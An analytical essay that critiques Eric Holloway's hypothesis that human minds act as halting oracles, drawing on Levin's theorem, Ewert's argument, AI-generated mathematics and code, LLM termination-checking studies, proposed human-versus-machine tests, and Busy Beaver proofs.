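Swamidass then asked what evidence there was that humans have any intelligence of this kind. This was the right question, because Holloway's definition can't show that people fit it, and they might have only the ordinary sort of intelligence. In the same thread, Holloway also pointed to programmers' success at writing code that halts, and the 2019 post adds the history of invention. These are at least attempts to support premise 2 independently, so it would be unfair to call his whole case circular.

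### Levin's own view of human reasoning

Levin, whose theorem Holloway relies on, thinks that humans can't create such information either. *Forbidden Information* is partly a reply to Gödel, who hoped that mathematicians could settle every clearly posed question by recognizing new axioms as true, in a way no machine could imitate. Levin argues that this is impossible "regardless of the methods used", including informal reasoning.

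For programs that toss coins, there is a proof. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, show that the chance of such a program producing the first n entries of a consistent and complete extension of Peano arithmetic falls rapidly to zero as n grows. Levin extends the prohibition to all physical processes with what he calls the Independence Postulate. Suppose n bits of mathematics define a sequence X, and k bits of directions locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Then

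I(X : Y) < k + n + c,

where c is a small constant. The truths of arithmetic have a short definition, and a library has a short address. All the mathematics ever published would therefore contain very little information about the full list of arithmetical truths, however brilliant its authors were.

Levin admits that nobody can prove this postulate. He supports it by arguing that we explain complicated processes through simpler ones, and that the deterministic and random processes in those explanations don't produce information of this kind. If people did create it, it would have to come from some elementary process with no further explanation. Levin can't rule out such a source, and Holloway's "infinite, non-physical realm" would be one, so they disagree about the postulate rather than the theorem. But Holloway can't cite the theorem as evidence for his view, because it is equally compatible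 with Levin's.

### Mathematics by AI

The claim that programs can't find mathematics beyond their code has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, a program can't produce much more information than it and its inputs contain. This is true, but it still allows programs to find every theorem that follows from short axioms. On the strong reading, programs can't make new mathematical discoveries. Holloway has leaned toward the strong reading too. According to his Mind Matters author page, *Eric Holloway*, he wrote that the nature of computing keeps the job of discovering novel theorems "quite safe at present".

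That is no longer tenable. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture concerns the number of edges one must walk along to get between two corners of a polyhedron. Hirsch asked whether n − d edges always suffice for a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs about 5% more than n − d edges, which left open whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough. The AI disproof showed that no polynomial is. Because a single polyhedron can't rule out every polynomial, the disproof needed a family of polyhedra for which the number of edges required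 outgrows any polynomial.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes "major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics". These results remove one reason for believing that people are partial oracles, because proving new theorems evidently doesn't require an oracle. They don't refute the hypothesis, since people might still have an ability that AI systems lack.

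Holloway could reply that the systems learned from human work. In another article on his author page, he says AI can't create its own information because training only applies a function to a dataset that people made. But human mathematicians also learn from earlier mathematics. If the disproof was already implicit in what the AI learned, then much of human mathematics was probably implicit in what mathematicians had learned. In that case, the history of discovery can't show that people exceed Levin's limit.

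### Ewert's algorithmic mind

Winston Ewert reaches a similar conclusion about AGI from nearly the opposite premise. He accepts that human problem-solving is an algorithm, so a program that matches it is possible. But he argues in *Programmer*, an excerpt from his 2023 chapter, that people can never build such a program because they can only build halting detectors weaker than their own. For the same reason, he argues, no AI could build a smarter AI, and the "singularity", a runaway sequence of ever more intelligent systems, will not happen.

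On ID The Future, Ewert argued that building a reliable halting detector requires knowing that it makes no mistakes. A program could search for a mistake, so judging the detector reliable means judging that this search never ends, which is itself a halting question. He thinks no detector can answer that question about itself or about a stronger detector, because of the same contradiction that rules out a complete halting program.

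The first problem is that building a detector doesn't require checking it. A one-line program that can't detect halting at all can take a detector that runs each program for 1,000 steps and change the limit to 2,000. The new detector covers more cases and is just as reliable, since it reports that a program halts only after the program has halted.

The claim about self-checking is also false for partial detectors. For example, a detector could label a program "runs forever" only when the program returns to an earlier state. A second detector could do the same but also give that label to one more program, which searches until it finds a program that the second detector wrongly labels "runs forever". Programs that return to an earlier state never stop, so the search could only succeed by finding that it had itself stopped, which it can't do before it stops. The search therefore runs forever,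 and the second detector correctly labels the program that looks for its own mistakes.

Ewert accepts that one can always expand a detector to cover more cases, but he asks how the builder could know that an addition is correct without already being as intelligent as the expanded detector. Sometimes a short proof is enough, as with the 2,000 steps. In other cases a builder can try many additions and keep the ones that work well, though the detector will then make some errors. People make errors too, and an AI doesn't have to be infallible to be more capable than its makers.

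### What it would mean for superintelligence

If Holloway is right, no program could surpass people at every intellectual task, so superintelligence in that sense is impossible. Ewert's argument would show only that we could not build it, either directly or by building something else that does.

Neither result would be very reassuring. People who worry about superintelligence mostly worry about systems that outperform us at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking. A system could do all of that and still fail to recognise some programs that never halt, even though a person can recognise them. The hypothesis doesn't imply that this human advantage is useful, since it could be limited to questions that nobody will ever ask.

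According to his author page, Holloway also maintains that AIs are "far from being independent superintellects" because they degrade into nonsense without human input. This claim is about how current systems learn and would need its own evidence.

Turing's theorem even gives some grounds for concern about AI safety, because it implies that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever take a certain harmful action. Such a checker would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, one could write a second program that runs the first and takes the harmful action only if the first halts, then run the checker on the second. Developers can still prove particular systems safe.

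## The proposed tests and the evidence

Holloway's main evidence comes from programming. In his 2019 post on Mind Matters, he observes that programmers have to pick programs whose halting status they know, and that they do so very reliably. He adds that nobody had fully automated programming, despite many attempts. He finds this easy to explain if the mind is a halting oracle and much harder if it is a computation. He had been blunter the year before in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, where he called it surprising that programmers can do this but can't automate it, unless people are halting oracles.

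Swamidass replied that this is not surprising. People often misjudge whether a program will halt, so they design software to guard against their mistakes. Even these safeguards sometimes fail, as when an application freezes and the user has to force it to quit.

Programmers also choose which programs to write. The halting problem is about arbitrary programs, but a programmer who needs to process a list writes a loop that handles each item once, and anyone reading it can see that it will finish. If it is hard to tell whether a loop ends, a sensible programmer rewrites it. A program that generates code can be just as cautious by writing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so that everything it produces halts. The proof checker Coq, which people use to write serious software, accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always finishes.

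### Code written by AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve it.

Programming is not fully automated, so Holloway's observation is still literally true. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

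But this is weak evidence for an oracle. The human part includes deciding what the software should do, which has little to do with judging whether it halts. And the models that write the code are ordinary programs. Although they learned from human code, they can write large amounts of working software without an oracle.

### Programs that judge halting

Software usually has to stop on every input, so running it once doesn't show whether it always does. A standard way to prove that a loop always ends is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass through the loop and can't fall forever. In a loop that counts down from 10, the counter is a ranking function.

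*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. The loop runs as long as x is above 0, and each pass subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x becomes 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and then −2, which ends the loop. No single linear function of x and y is a ranking function for this loop. For example, x can rise at first, while −y falls on every pass but has no fixed lower limit. But −y only has to fall until y is positive, because x falls on every pass after that. Together, the two quantities prove that the loop ends from any starting point.

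Their system uses a language model to propose a ranking function, which a conventional program then checks. If the check fails, the model gets an explanation of the failure and tries again. The system proved that 333 of 358 single-loop C programs terminate, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of the termination category in a 2026 software verification competition. Together, the two tools proved termination for 346. Because all 358 programs terminate, the experiment doesn't test whether the system can recognise programs that run forever.

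Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested both kinds. They gave language models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of the same competition, about a third of which can run forever on some input. The scoring penalizes guessing, since a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" scores 0. The researchers sampled ten answers per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". This way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,520 and 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition.

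The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an infinite path through the program for a checker to validate, and it succeeded only about 41% of the time. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer. The AI's ability to often get the answer right without being able to prove it looks similar to the intuition that Holloway finds in programmers, even though the AI is an ordinary program.

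Neither study gave the same tasks to human programmers. That comparison is necessary because Holloway's argument depends on people being better at these tasks than programs are.

### The broken checkerboard

In April 2020 Holloway proposed a test of his own, the "broken checkerboard", in *A Scientific Test for True Intelligence*, published by Mind Matters. It uses a grid of black and white squares with visible patterns, such as lines, and some random noise. A few squares are blue, and the task is to work out whether each should be black or white. One blue square in his example lies on an otherwise unbroken black line, so it should be black. Another has a black neighbour but should be white, because the neighbour is probably noise on a white line.

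Holloway says that the task builds on satisfiability, the first problem shown to be NP-complete, and is very hard for computers even at sizes a person can manage. The number of possible puzzles soon exceeds the size of the universe. He concludes that if people can solve the puzzles easily, the mind is "not reducible to any sort of computer algorithm". He admits that this isn't the ultimate test of intelligence, but considers it a scientific one because it could falsify the view that the mind is a computation.

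Human success on NP-complete problems couldn't show that the mind is a halting oracle, because a program can solve any such problem by trying every possibility. A person who solved huge instances at a glance would show that the mind is extremely fast, but a program could still give the same answers more slowly.

The number of puzzles doesn't matter either. A 17 by 17 grid has 289 squares, so it has 2²⁸⁹ black-and-white patterns, or about 10⁸⁷. That is too many to store an answer for each, but one short program can handle them all, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. Five blue squares can be filled in only 32 ways, but a program needs a precise rule for which of the 32 fits the pattern best, and the post doesn't give one. Without that rule, it isn't clear what counts as a correct answer, let alone whether finding it is NP-complete.

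Holloway was more careful in the preceding post of the series, Mind Matters' *What's Hard for Computers Is Easy for Humans* (2020). If people could solve NP-complete problems too large for any computer, he saw three possible explanations:

1. The particular problems happen to be easy.
2. The mind has access to a special algorithm for NP-complete problems.
3. The mind operates on a non-physical plane.

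Holloway planned to exclude the first by picking problems at random and running many tests, but he conceded that the second would be "more tricky" to eliminate, and the checkerboard post does not address it.

Choosing problems at random wouldn't exclude easy ones either, since random instances of an NP-complete problem are often easy. Holloway points out that 266 yes-or-no variables have more combinations than there are particles in the universe, but good solvers routinely handle formulas with many thousands of variables without checking each combination.

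According to the same post, if nobody can find NP-complete problems that people solve easily, "the human mind is probably reducible to a computer program". This conclusion is hasty, since the mind could be uncomputable and still bad at these problems. But Holloway himself came close to reporting such a failure when he conceded in 2021 that people can't easily find the best solutions to large NP-complete problems.

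He nevertheless ends the same article, Mind Matters' *An Alternative to the Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2021), by concluding that the mind solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which grows only modestly with the size of the problem. He argues that people may use a different fast method for each instance, and that discovering new methods is an undecidable problem, so the mind must create information. But a program can also try one method after another and keep whichever works, and the article doesn't show that people can find the best method in every case, which no program can do. He prefers his explanation to more ordinary ones because of a principle he calls "Holloway's chainsaw", which is to choose the most powerful explanation over the simplest. Anyone following that principle would choose an oracle over a computation whatever the evidence was.

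A useful version of the checkerboard test would compare people and software as the puzzles grow. The tester would generate grids from known rules, add a fixed share of noise, and record the speed and accuracy of people and the best available solvers at, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 squares a side. If the solvers' times rose sharply while people's barely changed, that would be a remarkable finding about human vision, and probably a sign of an algorithm that computer scientists had missed. *Computational complexity of decisions* (Franco, 2021), a Melbourne doctoral thesis that sets out to quantify computational hardness and its effects on human problem-solving, shows that this kind of research is feasible.

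Nobody seems to have run the checkerboard test itself. None of the more recent titles that Mind Matters lists under Holloway's name reports a result.

### The Terminator test

In *Move Over Turing and Lovelace* (Mind Matters, 2021), Holloway calls for a "Terminator test" to distinguish humans from dangerous machines. He infers from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, that nobody can guarantee an AI is benevolent, and concludes that people will need such a test. It must avoid passing a machine as human, but he considers mistaking a human for a machine no great problem. He suggests looking for tasks among halting and NP-complete problems, says there has been "zero research" on the subject, and challenges readers to develop a test.

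Holloway doesn't propose any specific questions. Halting questions like those in the verification competition would be a poor choice now, since language models do well on them and many people would fail. A test also has to be judged by how often it mistakes humans for machines, because a test that everyone fails would never mistake a machine for a human.

### The 2016 experiment

Before he wrote about halting oracles, Holloway ran an experiment that compared people with an algorithm. In *High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning*, Holloway and Marks (2016) tested whether people could help build models that sort data into two classes. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

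Each worker saw a scatterplot of about 100 data points, showing only two of the dataset's many variables, and drew boxes around regions that seemed to belong to one class. A progress bar showed how accurate the boxes were on other data, and the researchers accepted only sets of boxes that scored above 50%. Each accepted set became a new feature, whose value was the set's accuracy score for data points inside the boxes and 0 for points outside.

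The researchers then trained XGBoost, a machine learning program, once on these features and once on the raw data, using only the variables that the workers had seen. The table shows the share of new cases that each version classified correctly.

| Dataset | Raw data | Workers' features |
|---|---|---|
| Madelon (synthetic) | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Car auctions | 0.521 | 0.481 |
| Homesite (real estate) | 0.795 | 0.723 |
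| Melbourne grant applications | 0.542 | 0.512 |
| Credit risk | 0.762 | 0.717 |

The workers' features did better only on Madelon, where the difference was three of 600 test cases, well within chance. In the car auction test, the researchers had balanced the two classes, so a coin toss would be right about 50% of the time, and the workers' features did slightly worse than that.

Holloway and Marks describe the human models as comparable to the standard approach but not better. They think this is probably because replacing exact values with boxes loses information. That is plausible, and it means the experiment was not a fair comparison of human and machine judgement. They didn't present it as a test of the oracle hypothesis, and it would be wrong to count it as a failed one. Better results from the human models wouldn't have supported the hypothesis either, because a program can also draw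 boxes on a scatterplot.

### What a finite record can show

All these tests share a limitation: they produce finitely many answers, which a program could simply store.

In *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, Swamidass cited the logician Martin Davis, who wrote about hypercomputation (computation beyond Turing machines) in general, not about Holloway. Davis called hypercomputation a myth and remarked that it amounts to saying that one can get uncomputable outputs from uncomputable inputs. A human oracle would need an uncomputable source, and no finite list of the oracle's answers could prove that the source was uncomputable.

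Holloway anticipates the objection in the 2019 post on Mind Matters and replies that the mind is much more likely to be a halting oracle than an algorithm. He says that enough tests can make the probability that it is an algorithm as small as one likes. He adds that if a single mind's range of possible actions required a program too large for the universe to store, the mind could not be a physical program.

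Repeated tests can rule out luck, but not the rival hypothesis that people run some program. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰ of getting 100 halting questions right. Some programs, however, are certain to get all 100 right, so a perfect record fits them as well as it fits an oracle. Further questions would eliminate some of these programs, but never all of them.

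Holloway could say that the remaining programs would have to get longer and longer, until an oracle became the simpler explanation. This seems reasonable to methodologists in other fields, who also give up theories that have to be revised for every new observation. If someone kept judging ever harder programs correctly after every known decider had failed, it would be fair to count this as evidence for the oracle hypothesis and take it seriously, even though finite data couldn't prove it.

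Nobody has such a record, and its answers would be hard to check. If the person proves that a program runs forever, a second program that lists proofs would eventually find the same proof. Without a proof, an examiner can only wait to see whether the first program stops.

The storage argument has a different problem, because a huge range of possible actions doesn't require a huge program, as the 17 by 17 grid shows. A record of what a person actually does in a lifetime wouldn't be too large to store either. A hundred years of video at a million bits per second comes to about 400 terabytes, which fits in a rack of disks. Holloway would have to show that no short program could produce the full range of what a person might do, and there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest possible. Even if he succeeded, the mind could still be computable, because a Turing machine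 has unlimited memory.

### The fifth Busy Beaver number

The Busy Beaver Challenge is probably the largest organised attempt by people to settle halting questions. It proved that a five-state machine started on a blank tape either stops within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues report how they determined whether each of the 181,385,789 machines involved halts.

A program that detects loops settled 175,373,810 machines, or 96.7%. Programs that search for a particular set of situations settled most of the rest. The set must include the starting situation, the machine must never be able to leave it, and the machine must never stop in it. A machine with such a set runs forever. One program of this kind settled 6,005,142 machines and another settled 6,577. For 40 more, the contributors supplied the set in advance, and the program only had to check it. Computer searches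 had found many of these sets, but people built some by hand. Another 183 machines ran until they stopped, and 24 reduced to machines that already had a proof.

That left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. Contributors used accelerated simulation to discover that one of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. The last one solved was Skelet #17, whose Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

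These 13 machines don't show human insight beyond the reach of programs, though they are the best candidates for it. Coq has checked all the proofs, so a program that lists every possible Coq proof would eventually find them. Five of the machines are variations on one design, which the programmer Georgi Georgiev marked in 2003 as easy to prove by hand. Contributors have since reported that a newer program, which turns that human insight into an algorithm, can settle all five.

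The figures also show that an unrefuted answer of "runs forever" is weak evidence of an ability to tell whether a machine halts. About six million machines remained after the loop detector had finished, and only 183 of them ever stop. Someone who knew nothing about these machines and answered "runs forever" every time would have been wrong on roughly one in 33,000.

Neither people nor programs have solved the six-state case. By September 2025 the collaboration had written about 2,000 individual proofs, and about 1,214 machines were still undecided. One of them, Antihydra, starts with 8. If the number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2; if it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. Repeating this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

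A probabilistic estimate puts the chance that Antihydra halts at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, so contributors are confident that it runs forever. But the estimate is itself a calculation, and some similar calculations have given halting as certain for a machine that provably never halts. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth Busy Beaver value. The computer scientist Allen Brady made the same prediction about the fifth in 1990, but that value has since been proved.
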